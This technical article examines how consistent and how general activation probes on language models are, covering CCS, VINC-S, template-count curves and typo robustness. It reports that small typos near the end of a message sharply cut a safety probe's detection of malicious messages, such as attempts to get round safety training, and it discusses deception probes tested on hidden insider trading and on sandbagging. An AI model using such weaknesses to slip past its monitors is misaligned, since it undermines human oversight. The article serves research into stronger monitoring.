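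David and colleagues compared how far small edits to a prompt rotated its activation with the average angle between activations for unrelated prompts. At the position their probe reads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that average was 34.6 degrees. A typing error ten tokens earlier rotated the activation by 4.7 degrees, or 14 per cent of the average. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, or 76 per cent.

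Many probes read only the last token, so a paraphrase that changes the end of a sentence is a harder test than one that changes the beginning. For each paraphrase, researchers should record the length in tokens, the final token and the word before it, then compare pairs that end alike with pairs that don't. If only the pairs with different endings are inconsistent, the problem is probably the token position the probe reads, and averaging over more tokens may help.

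The rewordings in *The Confidence Manifold* change only the opening, so the probe reads the same final token each time. The paper reports that AUROC fell from 0.998 on the training answers to 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. It attributes the fall to wording, but nearly all of it probably comes from the questions being new, because the paper's probe for the same model scored only about 0.94 on new questions without rewording.

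### Negation consistency is a different test

CheckList also has directional tests, in which a change to the input should move the output in a known direction. Negating a statement is one such test for truth probes, because it should reverse the probe's verdict.

A probe can be consistent across paraphrases but not under negation, or the reverse. If the word "not" has no effect on its score, a probe could score 2 on every wording of a statement and of its negation. It would then be perfectly consistent across paraphrases but not at all under negation. Another probe might score a true statement 2 and its negation −2 in one template, then −2 and 2 in another. Negation flips the sign of its score in both templates, but each statement gets opposite signs in the two templates.

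Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds a form of negation consistency into a probe's training. The researcher adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement, and the probe turns each version's activation into a probability, p⁺ and p⁻. Training needs no labels. It minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the easy solution of giving 0.5 to both.

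Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to pairs of opposed claims, one safe and one harmful. Their contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both claims or rejects both:

CI = p⁺(safe) × p⁺(harmful) + p⁻(safe) × p⁻(harmful)

If the probe gives the "Yes" versions 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" versions the remaining 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. If it gives the "Yes" versions 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

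As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.322 on average, so the result depended on the negation, not only on the words around it. The index differed by just 0.073 between a dataset made entirely by negation and one that also contained opposed claims in different words.

Sadiekh and colleagues take the small difference as evidence that their measures are robust to rephrasing. However, the two datasets contain different sentences, and their averages could match even if rewording a claim always changed its score. A test of paraphrase consistency would need several wordings of the same safe claim.

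## What does consistency show that accuracy hides?

Comparing a probe's scores for the same item in different wordings shows which items a rewording affects. Accuracy and AUROC summarise a whole test set, so both can stay almost the same while many verdicts change.

### The same messages with typing errors

In the typing-error test described in the first section, David and colleagues used a linear probe to detect malicious messages, such as attempts to get round a model's safety training. The probe reads the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 168,440 messages came from 29 public datasets, and about a third were malicious. They trained the probe on unaltered messages, then scored each test message both as written and with typing errors added.

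The edits were of five kinds, all common in hurried typing: replacing a final question mark with a full stop, mistyping a letter in the last word, mistyping a letter in an earlier word, capitalising a letter just before punctuation, and adding or removing the final full stop. Not every edit fits every message, and the average was 3.3 changed characters.

| Measure | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
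| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Malicious messages detected at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Malicious messages detected at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |

At the stricter threshold, the share of malicious messages that the probe missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6 to 14.6 per cent. AUROC barely reflects this increase because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and rates below 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of that range. A 12-point drop in detection at all rates below 1 per cent would lower AUROC by only 0.12 × 0.01, or 0.0012. At higher false-alarm rates, the probe still detects nearly all malicious messages.

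The loss came from a minority of messages whose scores moved towards the wrong side. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median change in score was about zero for both harmless and malicious messages, but one malicious message in twenty lost at least 0.49, and one harmless message in twenty gained at least 0.185. The 85.4 per cent figure already includes a threshold reset to keep false alarms at 1 per cent on the altered messages.

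David and colleagues had three models respond to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the responding model had understood the same request both times in each of 594 pairs. It found that the altered message kept the user's intent in 94.6 per cent of pairs, the figure given in the previous section. That figure combines the typos described above with a much harsher treatment that put a typo in every second word. For the lighter typos alone, it was 98.7 per cent. The responses themselves were equivalent less often, in about 88 per cent of the pairs with lighter typos.

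### Verdict changes that cancel out

The detection rates give only the net effect of the typos. If some malicious messages became easier to detect, the verdict must have changed for more than 12 per cent. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) counted such changes directly for 768 probes that classified film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam or not. Instead of adding typos, Khatri kept the input text the same and varied the numerical precision and the number of texts processed at once, both of which affect how the hardware rounds numbers.

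At the last input token, only 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. Khatri also applied probes to the tokens the models then generated. Rounding sometimes led a model to generate different text, and on those examples 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, although the original review or message and its label stayed the same. Where the generated tokens matched, 0.12 to 0.15 per cent of verdicts changed.

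Verdicts changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy. If 14 verdicts in a thousand go from right to wrong and 12 go the other way, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points although 26 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's data, the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0005. Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement example by example.

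### How a typo reaches the probe

To see how typos affect activations, David and colleagues replaced single letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard, using only replacements that kept the number of tokens the same. These typos rotated the activation at the edited token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, the range given in the first section. The activation's length hardly changed, and the rotation showed no clear trend from early to late layers in any of the three models.

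The effect of a typo faded quickly, falling below 15 per cent of its original size after about ten tokens. A second typo nearby made the effect about 1.6 times as large, while one further on caused a new jump at its own position. Most of the five edits fall near the end of a message, where a last-token probe is most vulnerable.

In one example, the researchers changed "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital. The activation at the probe's position rotated by 44.2 degrees, more than the 34.6-degree average between unrelated prompts. The model identified the typo and still answered "Paris". The rotation alone doesn't show whether the probe's classification changed.

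### Reading more tokens, or reading later

If the damage is concentrated at a few tokens, reading more of the message should help. This table gives the change in detection at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, in percentage points:

| Probe | Typos mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
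| Attention, learned weights on all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging dilutes the damage from a few bad tokens, but when half the words contain errors, the average includes that damage. Attention and MultiMax probes can rely on the less affected tokens. A more complex probe doesn't help by itself, since a small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

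David and colleagues recovered about 70 per cent of the loss by adding random combinations of typos to the training messages. The new probe detected 93.8 per cent of malicious messages with typos and 97.5 per cent of those without.

The most effective remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and train the probe on the activation at the end of that text. Most of the disturbance has faded by that point, and detection was 99.3 per cent on clean messages and 98.7 per cent on those with typos. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the model's reply.

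Even with the added text, typos affected the probe more on unfamiliar datasets. On the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes, typos lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it, though the probe without it also started from a lower accuracy and had less room to fall. After typos, detection was still higher with the added text, at 42.7 per cent against 35.4, so the remedy improved accuracy on these datasets without improving consistency.

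The wording of the added text also matters. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared several versions on held-out datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to label the message malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 0.038, and asking for the meaningless labels A or B raised it by 0.036. An instruction to read carefully left the average almost unchanged, but AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They did not repeat the typo test with the new versions. Developers can at least choose this wording, unlike the wording of users' messages.

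### Training a probe to be consistent

Another approach is to make consistency part of the training objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general form for such methods, which minimise the average of

d(f(x,τ), f(x,τ′))

where x is the item, τ and τ′ are two versions of it, f is an output or internal state, and d measures the difference. No labels appear in the formula. If f is a probe's score and d is the squared difference, the average over random pairs of wordings is twice the variance of the item's scores.

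VINC-S, an early method of this kind, penalises that variance. Its name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Belrose, Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI developed it in 2023 and published it in 2024. They wanted to improve on CCS, the label-free method from the previous section, whose results can vary from run to run.

The invariance term follows from the formula for a probe's score. Let h̄ be the average activation over an item's wordings. In one wording, the score differs from the item's average score by w · (h − h̄). The square of that difference is

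wᵀ(h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀw

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Averaging over the wordings gives wᵀC(i)w, where C(i) is the covariance matrix of the item's activations, a table of how their entries vary together. Averaging again over items, and adding the same quantity for the negated statements, gives a single matrix C. The penalty is wᵀCw.

A direction that gives every text the same score, like the constant probe from the first section, would make this penalty zero, so VINC-S has three other terms. In the table, x̄⁺ is a statement's average activation over its wordings and x̄⁻ is the average for its negation:

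| Term | Matrix | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | V = Cov(x̄⁺) + Cov(x̄⁻) | Scores that differ between items |
| Invariance | −C | Scores that stay the same across wordings |
| Negation consistency | N = −Cov(x̄⁺, x̄⁻) − Cov(x̄⁻, x̄⁺) | Opposite scores for a statement and its negation |
| Supervision | S, from the average true and average false activations | A large gap between true and false statements |

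Each term has the form wᵀ(matrix)w, so they combine into one matrix:

M = αV − βC + γN + σS

The weights α, β, γ and σ set how much each term counts. The task is to find the w of length 1 that makes wᵀMw as large as possible. The length has to be fixed because otherwise multiplying w by 10 would multiply any positive value by 100. At the maximum, calculus gives

Mw = λw

so w is an eigenvector of M, a vector that M rescales without turning it off its line. Since w has length 1, wᵀMw equals λ, and the best w is the eigenvector with the largest λ. A standard algorithm finds it without the random starting point that CCS needs. A few labels are still necessary to decide whether high scores mean true or false, because w and −w do equally well.

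Suppose two unrelated entries of the activation are candidates for the probe. The first has a variance of 4 between items and 3 across wordings, and the second has variances of 2 and 0.5. With the variance term alone, the method chooses the first entry, because 4 is larger than 2. An invariance term with equal weight subtracts the variance across wordings, which leaves 1 for the first entry and 1.5 for the second, so the method chooses the second.

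EleutherAI tested the method on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks. Its models answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob, where a truth probe should disagree with the model's answer. These are the average AUROCs over all layers, with one uniform frame around the paraphrases:

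| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means (supervision term only) | 0.63 |
| Contrast-pair baseline (variance and negation consistency) | 0.611 |

The best settings all used variance and left out negation consistency, a term that lowered scores. Settings with and without the invariance term both fit that description, so the small gain over difference-in-means is not evidence that invariance helped. The researchers wrote that invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

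The benchmark was also a poor test of the invariance term. Before fitting, EleutherAI removed linear information about which paraphrase each activation came from, and at test time it averaged scores over the paraphrases. Both steps reduce the effect of wording with or without the invariance term. Generalizing from Alice to Bob is also a different challenge from generalizing to an unseen paraphrase.

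Later evidence from other kinds of model is not encouraging either. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports adding a consistency penalty to a small text classifier. Accuracy went from 91.56 to 90.92 per cent and consistency from 89.4 to 89.0. Both changes were within the noise. The altered texts were made by swapping, deleting or repeating words, so some may have been poor paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues did raise a language model's consistency with such a penalty, but its accuracy fell sharply when they trained it on consistency alone.

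### Other features are consistent too

A more basic problem is that consistency without labels does not single out truth. Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that few other features would satisfy its conditions (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy them perfectly (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023).

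A probe can reach zero CCS loss by predicting any feature b that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability b and the "No" version 1 − b. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first part of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second part is zero as well.

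Paraphrase invariance doesn't rule out such features either, as the continent probe in the first section showed. The invariance term can exclude a feature that changes between paraphrases, but not one that the paraphrases share.

The theorem shows that such probes can exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the language model Chinchilla-70B. They used film reviews, which a probe should classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for CCS and two other methods that use no labels. Many CCS probes instead distinguished Banana from Shed perfectly, and which ones did so depended only on their random starting points.

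In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have detected whether the word for Alice's view matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than an opinion as such.

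In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, and nearly half of the CCS probes matched her answers on new texts about companies. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce this result on three other models, but they did reproduce the failure with random words.

The same problem can arise without anyone planting a distraction. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) solved a related eigenvector problem on COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects. The direction with the largest eigenvalue seemed to track whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and its accuracy was close to chance. The second direction reached 70 per cent, slightly above the best of 30 CCS runs. If two eigenvalues are large, the data may contain more than one consistent feature,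 but a researcher can't tell from the eigenvalues which one is truth.

### How labels and further constraints help

If only a few features resembled truth, a researcher might answer the objection by finding them all and picking the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because models benefit from representing what many different people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions.

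Further constraints can remove some distractions. Laurito and colleagues averaged the activations of the two answers to each question, which leaves mostly what the answers share. They grouped questions with similar averages, then centred and rescaled the activations within each group. In the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

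Labels are the more direct solution. Logistic regression worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, because Alice's opinion and the random words were unrelated to the labels and so could not help it classify the training data. But someone has to supply the labels, which is difficult for questions that people can't answer.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a compromise that uses labels only from an easy task. They trained probes on true and false comparisons of numbers, either using only those labels or adding the CCS loss on unlabelled examples of the harder task. They also tested methods that use no labels. When the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra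 punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. The exceptions combined many unsupervised probes. Labelled comparisons of numbers don't help a probe separate truth from political leaning, because those comparisons have no political leaning. Labelled examples can rule out a competing feature only if they include cases where that feature and truth disagree.

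## How does accuracy change as training templates are added, and why do gains shrink?

As training templates are added, a probe's accuracy on unseen templates should rise quickly at first and then level off. Each template adds its own quirks to the probe's direction. Averaging over several templates cancels most of these quirks, and most of the cancellation comes from the first few templates. No published study appears to plot a probe's accuracy against the number of training templates with everything else held fixed, so this expectation rests on a simple model and on experiments that varied something close to template count.

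### Drawing the curve

A template-count curve plots accuracy on unseen templates against k, the number of templates in the training data. Suppose a researcher has 30 templates and 500 cities, with one true and one false claim about each city. The researcher sets aside 10 templates and 100 cities, which gives a test set of 2,000 texts. The training data then uses the other 400 cities and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the remaining 20 templates.

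The number of training texts should stay the same as k increases. Here each of the 800 training claims appears once. At k = 1 they all use the same template, and at k = 16 each template gets 25 cities. If every claim appeared in every template, the probe at k = 16 would learn from 12,800 texts, and the curve would mix the effect of new wordings with the effect of more data. Both claims about a city should use the same template to keep the labels balanced.

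At each k, the researcher trains probes on many random subsets of k templates from the 20 and averages their scores. Adding templates in only one order can give a misleading curve, because one unusually helpful or harmful template shifts every point after it. The spread in scores between subsets becomes less informative as k grows. Any two sets of 16 templates drawn from 20 share at least 12, so their probes will agree more than probes trained on separate sets would.

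The layer and the penalty on large weights should be the same at every k. Tuning them separately for each k would favour larger values, because a researcher can hold out training templates for tuning when there are several, but not when there is only one.

The test set also stays fixed, so that hard test templates lower the whole curve instead of changing its shape. It still needs enough templates to measure accuracy precisely. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested language models on 100 maths-problem templates, each filled in 20 ways. The standard error of a model's score was 2.29 percentage points. Going from 10 versions of each problem to 20 reduced it by only 3 per cent. Halving it would take about 400 templates, and with only ten templates it would be about 7 points. Differences between points on a template-count curve are more precise than the individual scores, because every probe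 is tested on the same templates.

Two more lines make the curve easier to interpret. One is the average score of probes refitted on each test template with the same 800 claims. The other is the original probes' accuracy on the test cities in the templates used to train those probes.

### A model of the shape

In template t, let m_t be the point halfway between the average activation of the true items and that of the false items. The two averages are then

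true: m_t + a + g_t

false: m_t − a − g_t

The vector a is the same in every template. The vector g_t is template t's own contribution to the difference between true and false. It is random, with an average squared length of τ². Individual items scatter around their class's average with standard deviation σ in every direction.

A difference-in-means probe trained on k templates points along a + ḡ, where ḡ is the average of the templates' g_t. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to a. The squared length of ḡ is therefore about τ²/k, and the squared length of a + ḡ is about |a|² + τ²/k.

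On a new template s, the distance from the midpoint to either class's average, measured along the probe's direction, is (a + ḡ) · (a + g_s) divided by the direction's length. The dot product is close to |a|², because g_s is nearly at right angles to everything the probe has learned. Dividing by the standard deviation σ as well gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

z(unseen) = |a|² / (σ√(|a|² + τ²/k))

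On a training template, g_t is part of ḡ, so it adds τ²/k to the dot product:

z(seen) = √(|a|² + τ²/k) / σ

If the scatter is normal and the threshold sits at the midpoint, accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. AUROC is Φ(√2 · z). With |a| = σ = 1 and τ² = 3, the results are:

| Training templates | Accuracy, unseen template | AUROC, unseen template | Accuracy, seen template |
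|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 98% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.84 | 92% |
| 9 | 81% | 0.89 | 88% |
| 30 | 83% | 0.91 | 85% |
| No limit | 84% | 0.92 | 84% |

Gains shrink because the τ²/k term falls more slowly as the number of templates, k, grows. Adding a second template cuts the term from 3 to 1.5, but adding a tenth cuts it only from 0.33 to 0.30. Once k is large, doubling the number of templates roughly halves the remaining gap between accuracy and its limit.

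Accuracy on seen templates falls for the same reason. A probe trained on one template can use any pattern that separates true from false in it, including quirks of its wording, and each added template makes those quirks less useful. A small gap between seen and unseen accuracy therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is near its limit, though that limit may be low.

A refitted probe scores 98 per cent in this example, against a limit of 84. The refitted probe can use g_s, but a probe that has never seen template s has no way to learn it. If a measured curve flattens well below the refitted probes, more templates of the same sort won't close the gap. (The limit also includes any surface cue that all the templates share, since the model counts it as part of a.)

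### Reading the curve's limit early

The model makes some predictions that a researcher can check with a few values of k. Rearranging the formula for unseen templates gives

1/z² = σ²/|a|² + (σ²τ²/|a|⁴) × (1/k)

so plotting 1/z² against 1/k should produce a straight line, and the line's value at 1/k = 0 gives the limit. In the example, 1/z² is 4 with one template and 2 with three. The line through those points reaches 1 at the left edge, which corresponds to 84 per cent accuracy.

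Under the model, the product z(seen) × z(unseen) equals |a|²/σ² for every k. If the product changes much as templates are added, the model doesn't fit. If it stays stable, its square root is the limiting z, so probes trained on single templates are enough to estimate that limit.

Ding and Zhang's experiment with five templates gives a rough illustration. Their probes averaged 98.0 per cent on the training template and 67.2 per cent on the others, which correspond to z values of 2.05 and 0.45. The square root of their product is 0.96, which gives a limit of about 83 per cent, and the predicted accuracy with four training templates is about 76 per cent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including well-placed thresholds, which several of these probes seem to have lacked.

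The number of training templates needed depends on the ratio τ²/|a|². A probe reaches 90 per cent of the limiting z when the number of templates is about 4.3 times that ratio, which is 13 in the example. If the ratio were 0.3, two templates would be enough.

The ratio also determines the cosine similarity that two single-template directions should have, which is |a|²/(|a|² + τ²), or 0.25 in the example. In the model's terms, the similarities Poulis and colleagues measured suggest that rewording an instruction gives a small g_t and adding one gives a large g_t.

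These results also cast doubt on the assumption that the g_t are independent. Templates from one family probably share much of their g_t. Let φ² be the average squared length of the part that a family shares and ε² that of the part unique to each template. With k templates spread evenly over F families, the term τ²/k becomes

φ²/F + ε²/k

Suppose φ² is 2.4 and ε² is 0.6, which keeps the total at 3. Three templates from three families still give 76 per cent accuracy on a new family. Adding nine more templates from the same three families raises that only to 77 per cent, while twelve templates from twelve families give 81 per cent. A curve can therefore flatten before the probe reaches its limit if the added templates contain no new kinds of wording.

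The other assumptions matter too. If the labels are unbalanced within templates, differences between the midpoints m_t affect the probe's direction. If activations vary more in some directions than in others, as they do in real models, how much a template's quirks reduce accuracy can depend on the direction of those quirks.

### More sentences or more templates?

So far the model has assumed enough training texts to measure each class's average exactly. With n texts in total, the average has an error of its own. If the scatter covers d directions, this error adds about dσ²/n to the squared length of the probe's direction:

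z(unseen) = |a|² / (σ√(|a|² + τ²/k + dσ²/n))

Adding texts shrinks the last term but leaves τ²/k alone. Keeping the earlier values and taking d = 100 gives:

| Training data | Accuracy, unseen template |
|---|---|
| 1 template × 1,000 texts | 68.9% |
| 1 template × 10,000 texts | 69.1% |
| 10 templates × 100 texts | 80.1% |
| 100 templates × 10 texts | 82.7% |

Ten times as much data in one template adds 0.2 points. Spreading the original thousand texts over ten templates adds 11.

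Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 tasks such as answering questions, summarising and completing stories. They drew training data from 41 datasets covering 14 of the tasks, and tested on the 8 datasets from the other three. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

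Average accuracy on the test tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks. Each new task also added examples, but the number of examples seems to have mattered little. With all the training tasks included, training on 10 examples per dataset (roughly 400 in total) worked about as well as training on 800 per dataset (up to 32,800 in total).

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Together with their main results, this gives both ends of a curve. "Unseen" here means that no dataset from the test task appeared in training:

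| Probe and training data | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, TruthfulQA only | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Difference-in-means, many datasets | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression, TruthfulQA only | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression, many datasets | 79.1% | 69.2% |

Difference-in-means behaves much as the model predicts, with seen accuracy falling and unseen accuracy rising until they are almost equal. The values in the seen column aren't directly comparable, because the first and third rows are for TruthfulQA and the others are for the eight test datasets.

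Logistic regression kept a gap of about ten points. Most of it came from two sets of news summaries, where accuracy rose from 64 to 90 per cent and from 81 to 96 per cent once the probe had trained on examples from the same set. The probe may have learned cues specific to those summaries, which difference-in-means is less able to fit.

The datasets differ in task and subject as well as wording, so these results don't show how much adding templates alone changes accuracy. They suggest that a researcher with a few hundred labels should spread them widely.

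### When one kind of data can replace another

Spreading training data across more kinds of examples helps only if the new kinds give the probe information that the old ones didn't. Checkervarty measured this for kinds of conversation, using probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. In one version, the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test data and asked for each in turn. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these and tested them on existing datasets, usually repeating each size with eight random samples. Averaged over the four writers, the AUROCs were:

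| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−p))

where n is the number of conversations, L the starting level, U the level the curve approaches and p its steepness. At n = m the fraction is one half, so m, the half-gain size, is the number of conversations that delivers half of the total gain. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions.

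The instruction probe could need more data because each kind of instruction failure is hard to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. Checkervarty distinguished between these explanations by training on three versions of the data for each test set: only the matching kind, all kinds, and all kinds except the matching one. The ratio R is the half-gain size for the mixture of all kinds divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. R should be about 1 if the kinds can replace each other, and about equal to the number of kinds if they can't. The last two columns give the share of the mixture's gain that remains without the matching kind.

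| Property | Kinds | R, generated | R, real | Gain left, generated | Gain left, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | about 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful | 4 | about 2 | 2.5 | 90% | 76% |
| Follows instruction | 6 | about 5 | 4.7 | about 67% | 51% |

Learning a single kind took about the same amount of data for all three properties, with a half-gain size of 7 to 11 generated conversations or 9 to 17 real ones. The instruction probe therefore needs more data mostly because examples of one kind don't substitute for examples of another. Checkervarty estimates that this accounts for 79 per cent of the difference in half-gain size, measured on a logarithmic scale, for generated data and 66 per cent for real data.

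Adding more conversations didn't make up for missing kinds of conversation. When the prompt described only the property, with one example, the instruction probe's AUROC at 590 conversations averaged 0.71 instead of 0.84. With one of the four writers, it peaked at 0.78 with 80 conversations and fell to 0.71 with 590. In the simple model, extra data of the same kind can be useless but not harmful. With a trained probe, it can be harmful, because more data gives the probe more chances to learn cues that work only in the training set.

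Another finding conflicts with the model more directly. Across all three properties, the class-mean directions for different kinds were about equally close to right angles, and accuracy on the matching kind was about the same. In the model, those two facts together would imply equal transfer. The discrepancy could arise because real activations vary more in some directions than others, or because Checkervarty's probes were not difference-in-means probes. It is another reason to measure transfer directly instead of inferring it from angles.

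Checkervarty offers a way to do that with little data. Train a probe on one kind, score it on the others, and call the resulting AUROC T. With K kinds,

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For real conversations, the formula gives ratios of 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1 at the median values of T, close to the measured 1.5, 2.5 and 4.7. It is less accurate for generated conversations, giving 3.0 for following instructions when the measured ratio was about 5. A researcher could apply the same formula to template families, but nobody seems to have tested this.

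Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking the probe on separate conversations from the same sources as the test data. For a template-count curve that strictly tests new wording, those checks should instead use templates from the training families.

### A mixture of templates that made some probes worse

Adding templates does not help every kind of probe. The Quirky Models benchmark from the previous section comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They compared three ways of writing its questions for Mistral 7B:

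- a single template for each task
- a mixture of ten or more varied templates, with one chosen at random for each example
- varied templates inside a standard frame that always ended with "Is the statement factually correct?"

As before, the probes were trained on easy questions with Alice, where the model answers truthfully, and tested on hard questions with Bob, where the model makes systematic errors. The score is the share of the AUROC gap between two reference probes that the tested probe recovers. A score of 0 means the probe is no better at finding the true answer than one trained to predict Bob's answers, and a score of 1 means it matches one trained on true answers with Alice.

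| Probe | Single | Mixture | Standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

(Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference-in-means direction for how the activations vary. A contrast pair is the same prompt followed by each of the two possible answers.)

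Mallen and colleagues report that the average over all their methods fell from 0.63 with one template to 0.41 with the mixture, and was 0.61 with the standard frame. The drop is in CCS and CRC, which find their directions without labels. The first three probes, which use labels and read the prompt's last token, did as well or better with the mixture, so the average is misleading.

This may be because CRC picks the direction along which the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair vary most. With one template, that direction may well separate true from false, but with ten it may separate one template from another. Labels prevent this, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' random-word experiment. The standard frame ends every prompt with the same question, which probably makes the templates' activations more alike.

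Training and test prompts came from the same pool, so none of these scores measures accuracy on unseen templates. They belong on the seen-template line, which the model predicts will fall as templates are added. Difference-in-means fell on contrast pairs but not at the last token. This is weak evidence about the labelled probes, because it comes from one base model and some differences are as small as 0.03, but CCS and CRC failed by too much to dismiss. A template-count curve for a label-free method may therefore slope downwards.

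### What a probe can't learn from one source

In the model, a probe trained on one template learns a + g and cannot separate the two parts. An experiment on deception probes shows how much this can reduce accuracy on other datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, using layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In two of the datasets, a model trades on inside information and then hides it, either in a report or when questioned. In the third, sandbagging, the model deliberately performs badly.

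The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the questioning and 0.606 on sandbagging. Refitted probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

Yoo and Skapars then broke the role-play activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and searched for a small subset that would transfer. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved AUROC on part of the target dataset, and stopped when no addition helped. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-play data. AUROC rose to 0.929 on reports, with 15 components on average, and to 0.832 on sandbagging, with 14. The role-play data had contained almost all the information the probe needed, along with components that made it less accurate on other datasets.

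Keeping only the components with the largest probe weights transferred about as well as using the full activations, so the weights did not help identify which components to keep. The model predicts this, because within a single source a quirk can separate the classes as well as the shared signal does.

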